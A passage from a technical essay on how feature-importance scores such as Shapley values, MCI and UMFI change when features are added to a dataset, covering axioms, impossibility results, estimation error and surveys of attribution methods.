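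Population monotonicity, an axiom from the economics of fair division, requires all existing scores to move in the same direction when a feature is added. Shapley values violate it, since cloning one XOR flip lowered that flip's score and raised the other's. Any score that satisfies the elimination axiom also satisfies population monotonicity when features are added, because no existing score falls. But population monotonicity alone guarantees little, since splitting the total value equally among all features satisfies it even if half of them are random numbers.

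Finally, "monotonicity" refers to a test for explanations of a single model. The analyst blanks out all the features, restores them one at a time in order of importance, and checks whether the model's output rises at each step.

| Property | What changes | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model | Satisfy it |
| Demand monotonicity | The feature's own value | Satisfy it if absent features take baseline values |
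| Elimination axiom | The list of features | Violate it |
| Population monotonicity | The list of features | Violate it |
| Monotonicity metric | How many features the analyst has restored | Can pass or fail |

### The argument for the elimination axiom

Catav and colleagues defend the axiom only for scores that explain data, not for scores that explain a model. Their argument has roughly these steps:

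1. A feature's importance is the predictive power it contributes, which depends on the other features available.
2. Some features show their power only in the right company, as the XOR flips do. Removing features can therefore hide importance, so a score may fall after a removal.
3. If a feature has shown high predictive power given some set of features, measuring more features doesn't take that power away.
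4. So adding features can reveal importance but never destroy it, and a score should never fall after an addition.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is true in one sense, because v(S with i) − v(S) stays the same however many other features are added to the dataset. But the conclusion, step 4, also assumes that importance should measure the largest contribution a feature makes to any set of other features. Someone who cares about a feature's average contribution, or its contribution when added to all the other available features, can accept step 3 and reject step 4, since both quantities can shrink as the dataset gains features.

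The axiom restricts the features' scores but not their ranks, and Catav and colleagues accept that a new feature may change the ranking by raising some scores more than others.

### The largest marginal contribution

Their own score, Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI), is a feature's largest marginal contribution to any set:

MCI(i) = max over S of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

MCI satisfies the elimination axiom because it takes a maximum over sets of features. Adding a feature creates more sets but leaves the values of the old ones unchanged, so the maximum can't fall.

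Adding a clone of feature j changes no existing score. Let S be the set to which an existing feature i contributes most. If S doesn't contain the clone, S was available before the clone was added. If S contains the clone and i is not j, replacing the clone with j gives a set that was available before, and i contributes the same amount to it. If S contains the clone and i is j, then j adds nothing to S, so S can't raise j's maximum contribution.

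Catav and colleagues prove that MCI is the only score that satisfies three axioms, provided that v never falls as a set grows. The first is the elimination axiom. The second, the marginal contribution axiom, requires a feature's score to be at least its leave-one-out importance. The third, minimalism, requires that no other score satisfying the first two axioms be smaller for any feature. To prove the result, let S be the set to which i contributes most, and delete every feature except i and the members of S. In this reduced dataset, the leave-one-out importance of i equals MCI(i), so the marginal contribution axiom requires a score at least that large. By the elimination axiom, restoring the deleted features can't lower the score. Every score that satisfies the first two axioms is therefore at least as large as MCI. Since MCI also satisfies them, it is the only score that satisfies all three.

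Minimalism is needed because giving every feature the value of the full set would also satisfy the other two axioms, even though it would make a column of random numbers as important as the best predictor.

The table compares MCI with the Shapley value in earlier examples. The value function is mutual information in the protein example and R-squared in the others.

| What joins the dataset | Existing feature | Shapley, before and after | MCI, before and after |
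|---|---|---|---|
| A clone of a coin flip | The original flip | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 |
| A second blood pressure reading | The first reading | 0.5 → 0.33 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Three more copies of f1 in the protein example | f1 | 0.65 → 0.15 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| The proxy Q, when the target is Z × W | Z | 0.5 → 0.23 | 1 → 1 |
| The second XOR flip | The first flip | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 1 |
| The microphone that records only hum | The first microphone | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 1 |

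In the protein example, f2 and f3 have an MCI of 0.25 each with or without the copies, so f1 stays in first place.

Catav and colleagues also tested how MCI behaves with estimated values. In one simulation, the target was 3A + 2B + C, and the dataset held twelve noisy copies of A, four of B and one of C. Shapley values reversed the true order, ranking the copy of C first, while MCI ranked the copies of A first. Using records of 7,889 patients with bloodstream infections, they predicted death with and without five blood measurements that correlate with the red blood cell count. Adding the five lowered the count's Shapley importance by 46% and raised its MCI by 32%. They also ranked ten genes related to breast cancer alongside five different random selections of 40 other genes. Switching from one selection to another changed the order of about 23% of the pairs among the ten genes under Shapley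 values, compared with 3% under MCI.

A score does well on these tests mostly by ignoring redundancy, and univariate importance ignores it too. Univariate importance matched MCI in the simulation with A, B and C, and it was almost as good at ranking the known cancer genes above the others. In Catav and colleagues' earlier version, which added three copies of the top-ranked feature, only the univariate rankings never changed. If every feature contributes less as the set grows, its largest contribution is to the empty set, so MCI equals univariate importance. MCI is therefore worth the extra computation only when the data contain synergy.

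### What MCI costs

MCI scores can add up to more than the value of the full set. Two coin flips whose XOR is the label each have an MCI of 1, although together they are worth only 1, and the scores of ten identical perfect predictors add up to 10. MCI therefore can't be used to divide credit or money. It also has a weaker property in place of linearity, which is that when a value function is the sum of two others, a feature's MCI is at most the sum of its two separate scores.

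Computing MCI exactly is also a problem, because it requires the value of every set of features. With 20 features, that means about a million sets and, usually, a trained model for each. Catav and colleagues show that checking sets of up to k features is enough if no feature needs more than k partners to reach its largest contribution. Analysts can also sample sets at random. The largest contribution in a sample can't exceed the true MCI if the values are exact, but it can if they are estimated, because the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

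MCI can also be positive for a feature unrelated to the target. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) describes a researcher who wants to predict cancer but has no data on smoking. Smokers chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum to people with earaches. Earaches are unrelated to cancer, but a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to be a smoker, so earaches help to predict cancer once gum chewing is in the dataset. The two-microphone example has the same structure, with the voice in the role of smoking and the hum in the role of earaches.

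Earaches also get positive Shapley and leave-one-out scores, but those scores can fall when another feature is added. Suppose we add a perfect recording of the voice to the two microphones, making both unnecessary. The leave-one-out importance of the hum falls from 0.5 to 0, and its Shapley value from 0.25 to 0.08. Its MCI stays at 0.5, and any other score that satisfies the elimination and marginal contribution axioms must also stay at 0.5 or more. So under these axioms, the importance of earaches can't fall even after the researcher measures smoking directly.

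### Removing dependence before scoring

Janssen and colleagues keep the elimination axiom but replace MCI with ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI). Before scoring feature i, they transform the other features into a cleaned set that is independent of i but, together with i, still carries all the original information about the target. UMFI is what i adds to this cleaned set:

UMFI(i) = v(cleaned set with i) − v(cleaned set)

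One way to clean the other features is to regress each on i and keep only the residual, the part that i doesn't predict. A clone of i leaves no residual, so it can't lower i's importance. In the microphone example, removing the hum from the first microphone leaves the pure voice. The hum adds nothing to that, so its UMFI is 0.

If mutual information is the value function and all variables are normally distributed, the first of the two blood pressure readings has an importance of 0.5 bits alone. When the second reading is added, its cleaned version carries 0.13 bits and the two readings together carry 0.79 bits, so the UMFI of the first reading rises to 0.79 − 0.13 = 0.66 bits.

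Janssen and colleagues prove three results for normally distributed data, with linear regression as the cleaning method and a value function proportional to mutual information. UMFI satisfies the elimination axiom, because adding features can't reduce the contribution of a feature that is independent of all of them. Adding a feature that is a function of the existing ones changes no existing score, and a clone gets the same score as its original. Finally, a feature has a positive score exactly when it causes the target, the target causes it, or the two share a cause. This last result also assumes that every causal link produces a statistical dependence, with no two links cancelling out.

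For other data, the definition doesn't always determine the score. In the XOR example, the flip X2 qualifies as a cleaned set for scoring X1, because it is independent of X1 and the two together determine the target. A column that records whether the flips differ also qualifies. X1 contributes 1 when added to X2 but nothing when added to that column, because the column is the target itself. The cleaning methods that Janssen and colleagues use adjust each feature separately, so they would leave X2 unchanged and give X1 a score of 1. The choice of cleaning method is therefore part of the definition of importance, not just a way to estimate it.

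Their experiments compare UMFI with MCI, using random forests to estimate the value of each set. In one simulation, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5 and also interact, while x₃ and x₄ have the same correlation but no interaction. UMFI ranked x₁ and x₂ clearly above the others, but MCI scored all four about equally. A set with x₂ already contains some of the information in x₁, so x₁ tends to make its largest contribution to a set without x₂, and that contribution doesn't reflect the interaction. In another simulation, with the same structure as the gum example, MCI gave more than half of the total importance to two features unrelated to the target, while UMFI gave them almost none.

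They also used the breast cancer data, with ten known cancer genes and 40 others whose values they shuffled among patients to remove any relation to the disease. They counted a method as correct about a known gene if the gene's median score over 200 runs was positive, and about a shuffled gene if the median was zero. They cleaned the data either by linear regression or by optimal transport, which adjusts each feature until its distribution is the same at every value of i. To make MCI feasible to compute, they assumed that no gene needs more than two partners.

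| Method | Genes classified correctly | Spread of scores between runs | Features scored in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI, at most two partners | 20% | 7% | 130 |
| UMFI, linear regression | 98% | 42% | about 4,000 |
| UMFI, optimal transport | 82% | 29% | about 3,000 |

Without the assumption about partners, MCI could handle only 19 features in an hour. Its 20% accuracy means it gave all 50 genes a positive score. The test is harsh on MCI, which takes the maximum of noisy estimates and so will rarely be exactly zero. MCI did give the known genes substantial scores. UMFI scores varied much more between runs, although UMFI is fast enough to make averaging many runs practical. In a hydrology dataset whose features overlapped more, neither cleaning method made the other features fully independent of the one being scored.

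### The case for letting scores fall

Pries and colleagues instead ask how much each feature contributed to the total. If a new feature adds no information, the total stays the same and the same credit is divided among more features. They list among their method's proven properties that an existing feature's importance can fall, and they warn users to expect it. When a feature is cloned, they consider it natural for its information to become "less valuable, as it becomes common knowledge".

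This argument seems right as a claim about a feature's value to someone who has the complete dataset. If a hospital already has one blood test, a second test that gives the same result is worth little, and the hospital could now drop either one. But the argument doesn't refute Catav and colleagues, who want to know which proteins are tied to a disease, because that doesn't depend on how many proteins are in the study.

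But a scientist may also want scores that can fall. Harel and colleagues mention a feature that records whether a person carries a lighter, which predicts cancer because smokers carry lighters. Once the researcher measures smoking, the lighter adds nothing to the prediction. A drop in its score would then reflect the discovery that smoking accounts for the lighter's relation to cancer. Under the elimination axiom, the lighter keeps its full importance. UMFI also gives it a positive score, because carrying a lighter and getting cancer share a cause.

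Janssen and colleagues defend such scores by pointing out that observational data can't distinguish a chain in which X causes Z and Z causes Y from a case in which Z causes both X and Y. If lighters (X) somehow caused people to smoke (Z), the statistics could look the same, and lighters would then be a real cause of cancer (Y). A score calculated from the data alone must be the same in both cases. This is a good reason not to give the lighter a score of zero, but it doesn't show that the score must stay as high as it was before anyone measured smoking.

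### Why no score can satisfy both sides

The coin flip and its clone are enough to show that the elimination axiom conflicts with efficiency and symmetry:

1. When X is the only feature and determines the target, efficiency gives it a score of 1.
2. After a clone joins, the total is still 1, so efficiency and symmetry give each of them 1/2.
3. The elimination axiom requires X to keep a score of at least 1.

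Dropping symmetry doesn't remove the conflict. The clone would also score 1 by itself, so the elimination axiom requires the two scores to sum to at least 2, while efficiency allows only 1. Efficiency and the elimination axiom are therefore incompatible whenever a dataset can contain two copies of a useful feature.

In the convex games described earlier, a division of the total can satisfy both, because a group is always worth at least the sum of what its members are worth separately. Redundant features are together worth less than that sum, so no division of the total can give each of them what it would have alone.

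The elimination axiom applies only to raw scores, so the conflict returns if an analyst converts MCI or UMFI scores to percentages. Percentages must sum to 100, so under either method the coin flip's share of the importance falls from 100% to 50% after cloning. Janssen and colleagues present their simulation results as percentages.

Verdinelli and Wasserman's alternative axioms omit efficiency but still allow importance to fall. They rule out any effect of correlation and require importance to equal the squared coefficient in a linear model. One score that satisfies them is the leave-one-out importance a feature would have if it were independent of the others, divided by its variance. Adding the second blood pressure reading lowers this score for the first from 1/4 to 1/9, because the first reading's regression coefficient drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for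 correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it makes the estimates more biased.

### Two further impossibility results

Harel and colleagues prove that MCI can't be consistent between single cases and the whole dataset. They ask for two things: the global value of each set should be the average of its local values, and the global importance of each feature should be the average of its local scores. Shapley values pass because of linearity. MCI fails because the average of several maxima can exceed the maximum of the averages. Their counterexample has two cases and two features, A and B:

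| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of B alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| MCI of A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MCI of B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Calculating MCI from the average values instead gives 0.5 for A and 1 for B. (The published proof misprints two of the numbers, but its conclusion holds.) The inconsistency appears only when minimalism forces the score down to the maximum. The elimination axiom doesn't cause it, since giving every feature the value of the full set satisfies both that axiom and the marginal contribution axiom, and averages correctly.

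Harel and colleagues also prove that three requirements can hold together only if no set of features has any value. The first is that whenever a model predicts perfectly, each feature has the same importance for the model as for the data. The second is that a feature scores zero if changing it never affects the model's output. The third is that any set of features with non-zero value contains at least one feature with a non-zero score.

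The proof again uses clones, such as a person's height in centimetres and in inches. One perfect model uses only the centimetres, and another uses only the inches. Each feature gets zero importance in the model that ignores it, and therefore zero in the data, even though either one determines the target.

Harel and colleagues say that SHAP satisfies the requirement about unused features, but only marginal SHAP does. Conditional SHAP meets the requirement that perfect models and the data agree. The theorem therefore shows that no method can satisfy both sides of the dispute over conditional and marginal scores.

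## Which changes are warning signs

If an old feature's importance should always stay the same when a new feature joins, then every change is a sign of a fault. There is a simple argument for this view:

1. Recording a new feature does not alter the old feature's relation to the target.
2. Importance should measure that relation.
3. So the old feature's importance should not change.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that recording temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor counts as important.

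The first premise is true if "relation" means the joint distribution of the old feature and the target, but then the second premise holds only for univariate scores. In the XOR example, the first flip is statistically independent of the target, just as an unrelated coin flip would be. A score that measures only each feature's own relation to the target must therefore treat them alike, even though the first flip predicts the target perfectly when combined with the second and the unrelated flip is useless. If "relation" means the old feature's relation to the target given the other features, the first premise is false, because adding a feature can change that relation. The first microphone's regression coefficient, for example, doubled when the second microphone was added.

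The Celsius example is still persuasive, but it is about the importance of temperature, not of a single column. Scored as a group, the two columns have the importance that temperature had before. Sengupta and colleagues' formal requirement is stricter. They delete the copy's score and compare the remaining scores with the explanation for an input in which one feature replaces the pair. An even split fails this comparison because deleting the copy's score removes half of the pair's credit. In the coin-flip example, an even split would pass if they added the two scores before comparing.

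### Every change needs a source

An importance score summarises a value function, which assigns a value to each set of features. Adding a feature creates new sets, and the value function then determines a new score for each old feature. If the software reports a different score, the difference must come from another source, such as estimation error or random variation between training runs. A change in importance is therefore a reason to check, but it is evidence of a fault only when the value function does not account for it.

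*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) gives each feature that a malware detector uses one exact copy. The order in which the distinct features first appear is still random, so a feature and its copy together keep the feature's old score, and each gets exactly half. With LightGBM, a library that builds decision trees one after another, the total importance of 20 original features fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%. This is almost exactly the loss that equal sharing implies, although the paper presents it as a failure of SHAP.

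The results with XGBoost, a similar library, are more worrying. Some groups of features lost more than 80% of their importance, while in others the originals sometimes gained importance after the copies were added. A feature that shares its credit equally with a copy cannot gain importance, so the new model probably used the two columns unequally.

The table lists changes that a value function cannot account for, along with the scores to which each rule applies.

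| Unjustified change | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|
| A null feature changes another feature's score | Any of the scores defined by a value function |
| A clone raises its original's score | The same scores, if the value of a set never falls as the set grows |
| The total of the scores changes although the new feature adds no information | Scores with efficiency, such as Shapley values |
| A score moves against the sign rules for independent or conditionally independent features, or by more than 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Shapley values, with the value functions for which those rules hold |

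Leave-one-out importance is not efficient, so its total can correctly fall from 1 to 0 when a coin-flip feature is cloned. The clone rule can fail for local scores, where marginal contributions may be negative. For example, if a feature contributes +1 on its own and −1 once a second feature is present, its Shapley value is 0. Cloning the feature raises this to 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, because the negative contribution loses more weight than the positive one.

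Tracing a change to the value function doesn't show that the value function was a good choice, as the example of the three binary digits made clear.

### Too few samples

A value function describes a population, but analysts usually estimate it from a limited number of rows. Pries and colleagues consider five features that each take a random value from 0 to 9, and a target that is unrelated to all of them. Every feature should score 0. But the features have 100,000 possible combinations, so in a much smaller dataset almost every row has a unique combination. The five values together then identify the row and therefore its target. As a result, the estimated total importance is 1, and each feature scores 1/5.

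The same error can take importance away from a real feature. Suppose the target equals a fair coin flip X, the dataset has 1,000 rows, and the analyst adds the five random columns. For each set of columns, the analyst predicts the target by its average among rows with the same values and calculates R-squared on those same rows. The expected results are:

| Random columns known | Possible combinations | Apparent R-squared without X | What X adds |
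|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

With six features, the Shapley value gives each row of the table a weight of 1/6. The estimated importance of X therefore falls from 1 to about 0.55, and the random columns share the other 0.45. With the true value function, the random columns are null features and the importance of X stays at 1. Calculating R-squared on data rows left out of the averages would expose the problem, because memorised combinations do not help predict those rows.

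### Forest scores that reward noise

Random forests have their own popular importance score, called impurity importance. Each split in a tree divides the cases into two groups by comparing one feature with a threshold, and the algorithm chooses the split that makes the target most uniform within the groups. A feature's impurity importance is the total gain in uniformity from all splits on that feature. It is fast to compute because it uses only numbers from training.

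In *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest to predict whether a New York rental listing would attract low, medium or high interest, and added a column of random numbers for comparison. By the forest's default importance measure, the random column scored higher than the number of bedrooms and the number of bathrooms. When they switched to permutation importance, using cases that each tree had not seen in training, the random column came last.

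The cause is the number of possible thresholds. A column of random numbers has a different value in every row, so the algorithm can try many more splits on it than on the number of bathrooms, and some of them fit the training data well by chance. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023), in *MDI+*, calculate the resulting error for a tree with fixed splits:

expected score = score without noise + (noise variance × number of splits on the feature) / number of rows

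With a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 rows, a useless feature with 200 splits gets an expected score of 0.2, while one with five splits gets 0.005. The formula probably understates the problem, because a real tree chooses its splits partly for how well they fit the noise.

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* demonstrates both parts of the error on Titanic passenger records. It adds one random column with a different number for every passenger and another with only three possible values. Both receive some importance because the score relies on training data, but scikit-learn describes the importance of the first as "really large". Since the library scales impurity scores to sum to 1, whatever a random column receives comes out of the real features' shares.

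### Unrealistic inputs

Permutation importance avoids that error but has the extrapolation problem described earlier. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain how it arises in forests, using two features with a correlation of 0.9, where only the first influences the target. The training data lie close to a diagonal line, so there are almost no cases where one feature is high and the other is low. For such combinations, each tree extends its prediction from one of the two nearest groups of real cases, depending on whether it happened to split on the first feature or the second. Shuffling the second feature creates many of these combinations and changes the predictions, which gives the feature importance it should not have.

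In a larger simulation by Hooker and Mentch, neural networks overrated correlated features, as forests did. At a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of model often ranked two correlated features above a third whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear models kept the correct order because their slopes are the same everywhere. So when a new correlated column raises an old feature's permutation importance, the rise may come from permuted rows that could never occur in real data.

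### Sampling error in Shapley values

With many features, calculating exact Shapley values usually takes too long, so software often estimates them from a sample, and the estimate changes from run to run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs on the same model and the same case often disagree substantially, sometimes even about the most important feature. This happens even when the model is confident in its prediction.

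An XOR flip's marginal contribution is 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Averaging over 100 random orders gives a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. If an analyst makes separate estimates before and after adding a null feature, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.07, although the true change is zero. With 10,000 orders per estimate, this falls to 0.007. Reusing the same orders, with the null feature inserted at random places, would remove the difference completely.

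### Retraining

Adding a feature to a model usually means retraining it, and retraining can reorder features even when the list of features stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how often this happens in 77 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models that differed only in the random seed, which determines the rows and columns each tree can use. They ranked the features in each model by average absolute SHAP value and looked at every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority.

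By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more. In a separate test on breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons.

The 68% figure counts datasets with at least one unstable pair, so it doesn't show how common unstable pairs are. A dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances to qualify. Even if only 5% of all possible models would reverse a given pair, that pair has about a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold in a sample of 20. Caraker and colleagues argue that the true figure is probably higher because 20 models can miss real instability, but they give the survey's power to detect it as 60% in one place and 32% in another. Correlated features are unstable only when they are about equally important. In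 data from a lending company, three pairs of correlated features never changed places because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more.

XGBoost is vulnerable because each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use one of two similar features, less of their shared signal is left for the other. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two scores, where ρ is the correlation between the features. At ρ = 0.9, this ratio is 5.3. In their simulations, the corresponding ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula predicts the direction of the difference more reliably than its size.

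Fixing the random seed only hides the problem. Without the random choice of rows and columns, all 50 models were identical. But training each model on a different 80% of the data again produced many unstable pairs.

### The impossibility theorem and averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues also prove that no ranking of features can have three properties at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher score. A stable ranking is the same for every model. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some models favour the first and others favour the second. The proof is short:

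1. Let one model give feature j a higher score than feature k, and let another give k the higher score.
2. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k.
3. A stable ranking keeps j above k for the second model.
4. A faithful ranking must put k above j for the second model, which is a contradiction.

The assumption is realistic for interchangeable features, since exchanging their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged.

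The theorem is correct, but it does not show that SHAP miscalculates anything, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. Someone explaining one model does not need a ranking that also fits other models. But it is a mistake to read one model's ranking as a fact about the data. If an analyst adds a feature, retrains once and sees two old features swap places in the ranking, the new feature may not have caused the swap.

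Their remedy is to train many models on the same data and average each feature's importance. The variation due to training then shrinks in proportion to one over the number of models. In simulations with correlated features, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. To keep the rate below 5% for a given pair, the number of models must be at least

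2.71 × (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the true difference between the two features' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of the difference from one model to another. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two tumour measurements, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so the formula requires about 120.

If two features are interchangeable, their averages will still differ slightly, in a random direction. Caraker and colleagues check whether the difference is larger than chance variation between models would produce, and report a tie if it is not. This makes the ranking more stable but incomplete, because tied features are left unordered.

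Explaining one large model is not a substitute. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, finds that a very large single model makes the instability worse. Its later trees still depend on which features the first trees happened to use.

Averaging describes what a training procedure tends to produce, so a rejected loan applicant can't use it to learn what the lender's actual model did. It also doesn't remove justified dilution, since exact copies still share credit in the average.

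### When the model is at fault

A suspicious score can correctly describe a bad model. Suppose the target equals X, but a model learns to predict X + 0.1N, where N is random noise with a variance of 1. When N is 2, it adds 0.2 to the prediction, so a marginal SHAP score of 0.2 for N is correct. If training had also shifted weight from X to N, the score of X should fall, because the new model relies less on X.

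Scores based on accuracy give different but equally correct answers. On new data, shuffling N leaves the average squared error at 0.01, so N has a permutation importance of 0. Retraining without N could remove the error, and N's leave-one-out importance would then be −0.01. Parr and colleagues found this pattern in their rental data, where removing the random column slightly improved both models. In such a case, the developer should fix the model rather than replace the attribution method.

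### Shares that must sum to one

Many programs and papers report importance as a percentage of the total. If a new feature gets a positive share, the combined share of the old features must fall by the same amount, even if none of their raw scores has changed. For example, a feature with an R-squared of 0.3 has 100% of the importance when it is alone. If an independent feature with an additive effect then adds 0.2 to the R-squared, the first feature's Shapley importance stays at 0.3, but its share falls to 60%.

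A share can even fall when the raw score rises. In the microphone example, adding the recording of the hum raised the Shapley importance of the first microphone from 0.5 to 0.75, while its share fell from 100% to 75%. Such falls are not faults, because a share measures a feature's importance relative to the total. But a reader who sees only percentages can't tell whether an old feature became less useful or a new one added to the total, so reports should also include the raw scores and their total.

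### Deliberate dilution

Someone can make a feature look unimportant by adding redundant features that lower its score. Suppose four independent features have additive effects, and a sensitive attribute has the highest Shapley importance, 0.4, ahead of the others at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding four exact copies of the attribute cuts its score to 0.08, below the other three. With a conditional value function, it is enough to add the copies to the feature list without changing the model. Exact copies are easy to spot, so a careful manipulator would use imperfect copies, which lower the score less but look like ordinary features.

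The fall in the attribute's score follows from the value function, so it is justified in the sense used here, and a check for unjustified changes would not catch it. An auditor also needs to ask why each feature is in the list and to score the attribute and its proxies as a group.

A developer can also retrain a model to use proxies instead of the attribute. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) describes a model retrained to suppress the influence of sex. The paper uses Shapley values to divide the model's demographic parity difference, the gap between the average outcomes it gives two groups, among the features. After retraining, sex had a score of zero, but the scores of marital status and relationship had risen. The total still showed the unfairness, because the scores sum to the gap however the credit is divided among features.

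A company could also exploit instability under retraining. Caraker and colleagues prove that if a proxy for a protected attribute is highly correlated with an ordinary feature and about equally important, an audit that compares their ranks in a single model is close to a coin flip. They present this as a reliability problem, but a company that trained five equally accurate models would have about a 97% chance that at least one ranked the proxy below the ordinary feature, and it could show the auditor that one. Averaging over models protects against this only if the auditor chooses the models.

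## How to test attribution methods for unjustified changes

To spot an unjustified change, we need to know what change to expect. The largest test of how scores respond to new features is a 2023 survey by Pries and colleagues, who compared their own method with every other one they could collect. The survey covered 468 global methods, mostly from R and Python packages. Only 196 were basic methods, and the rest paired some of those basic methods with different models or selection rules. The researchers ran each method once, with default settings, on 28 small synthetic datasets and used 18 tests to check the scores. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

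### A survey of 468 methods

The datasets include the three binary digits and the XOR flips from earlier examples. Pries and colleagues included every combination of values in exactly its expected proportion instead of drawing rows at random, so sampling error in the data can't explain a wrong score. They ignored differences of up to 0.01.

| What happened | Methods | Methods with a result |
|---|---|---|
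| Adding a feature raised at least one old score | 243 | 459 |
| Adding a feature lowered at least one old score | 314 | 459 |
| A clone raised its original's score | 58 | 423 |
| The total changed although the new feature added no information | 369 | 461 |
| Putting the same columns in a different order changed a score | 288 | 460 |
| The XOR flips got the expected 1/2 each | 13 | 434 |

The survey applied one set of expectations to methods that measure different things, so these counts do not show how many faults each method has. The expectations were properties that Pries and colleagues had proved for their own Shapley-based method. That method passed all 18 tests, and the next best methods passed 11.

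Adding a clone of a useful feature must raise the total of univariate scores, because the clone gets a positive score and no other score falls. Adding a feature with no new information can only lower the total of leave-one-out scores or leave it the same. Both kinds of method can therefore fail a test for changes in the total while working correctly. However, the total rose in at least one comparison for 279 methods and fell in at least one for 232, so it did both for at least 142. Neither univariate nor leave-one-out totals can rise in some comparisons and fall in others if the software calculates the scores exactly.

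The XOR result also overstates how badly the methods perform. A correct leave-one-out score gives each flip 1, so it fails the test, as does any method that reports scores in other units. Some failures came from the model rather than the attribution method. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, gave all features a total of zero on the XOR data. By default it adds up trees with a single split each, and such a sum can't represent XOR. Its zeros fairly describe a model that has learned nothing from either flip.

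### What the survey did not check

Pries and colleagues counted one failure if a method's scores never rose and another if they never fell. This is reasonable for a Shapley value but not for a univariate score, which should not change when a feature is added. The test was also too easy for methods whose scores did change, because they passed if any existing feature's score moved by more than 0.01 in the given direction in any comparison. According to the survey's own expected scores, a rise was correct in only two of the nine comparisons, both with XOR data, but a method also passed if its scores rose only in the other seven.

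The survey could have included a stricter test. It lists the expected scores for the XOR flips with a clone of one of them (1/6, 1/6 and 2/3), but its tests of exact values omit that dataset. A method could therefore lower the score of the wrong flip undetected.

Random variation between runs can also look like an effect of adding a feature. Pries and colleagues report two runs of a random-forest method on the binary digits, with a clone of one digit and a column that determines the target. The clone scored 12.1 in one run and 11.4 in the other, while its original scored 11.7 and then 12.0. The two identical columns swapped ranks, and the clone's score changed by 70 times the tolerance, although nothing had been added between runs. The scores of 288 methods changed with the order of the columns, which suggests that this kind of variation was common. Chance may therefore explain some of the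 58 methods in which adding a clone raised the original's score.

The ranking of methods needs the most caution. A program that scored every feature zero, whatever the data, would pass 10 of the 18 tests. Its scores would never be negative, identical features would get equal scores, the total would be stable, and adding a clone of a feature would never raise a score. Fourteen of the top 20 methods passed exactly 10 tests. One of the 14 is named "null", the usual name in R for a model that ignores its inputs. Several other methods in the top 20, such as Cramér's V and Spearman's correlation, measure each feature's own association with the target, so adding a feature can't change the existing scores. Of the top 20, 16 never raised a score and 14 never lowered one. The mutual-information method on the list scored both XOR flips zero.

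Pries and colleagues say that the tests differ in difficulty and that they weren't trying to find the best method. The survey is good evidence that methods with similar names and purposes behave very differently when a feature is added, but weak evidence about how many of them are faulty.

### A later test with noisy copies

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later experiment in *MCIR*. They took the dominant feature in simulated household electricity data, added 1 to 32 slightly noisy copies of it, and scored the features of a random forest. The copies had correlations of about 0.98 to 0.995 with the original. As the number of copies rose from one to eight, the original's share of total importance fell from 41% to 5% under SHAP and from 48% to 19% under permutation importance. It fell only from 64% to 51% under their own score, which measures how much information a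 feature adds about the model's output beyond what a few closely related features provide.

They treat the smaller fall as better but don't calculate how large the fall should be. A method that divides credit should give the original feature and each near-copy almost the same amount. The table compares the original's reported share of the group's total importance with an equal split.

| Noisy copies | Equal split | SHAP | Permutation |
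|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

The original feature's importance fell by less than it would have if the two columns had shared it equally, probably because the forest used the column without added noise more often. If anything, the drop is too small, even though it looks alarming.

A prediction would also have drawn attention to the whole family's share of the total. If the features' effects roughly add up, that share should stay about the same however many copies the family contains. Dividing one set of reported averages by the other gives a share under SHAP of about 53% with one copy and 35% with eight. This drop needs an explanation, but Sengupta and colleagues don't discuss it.

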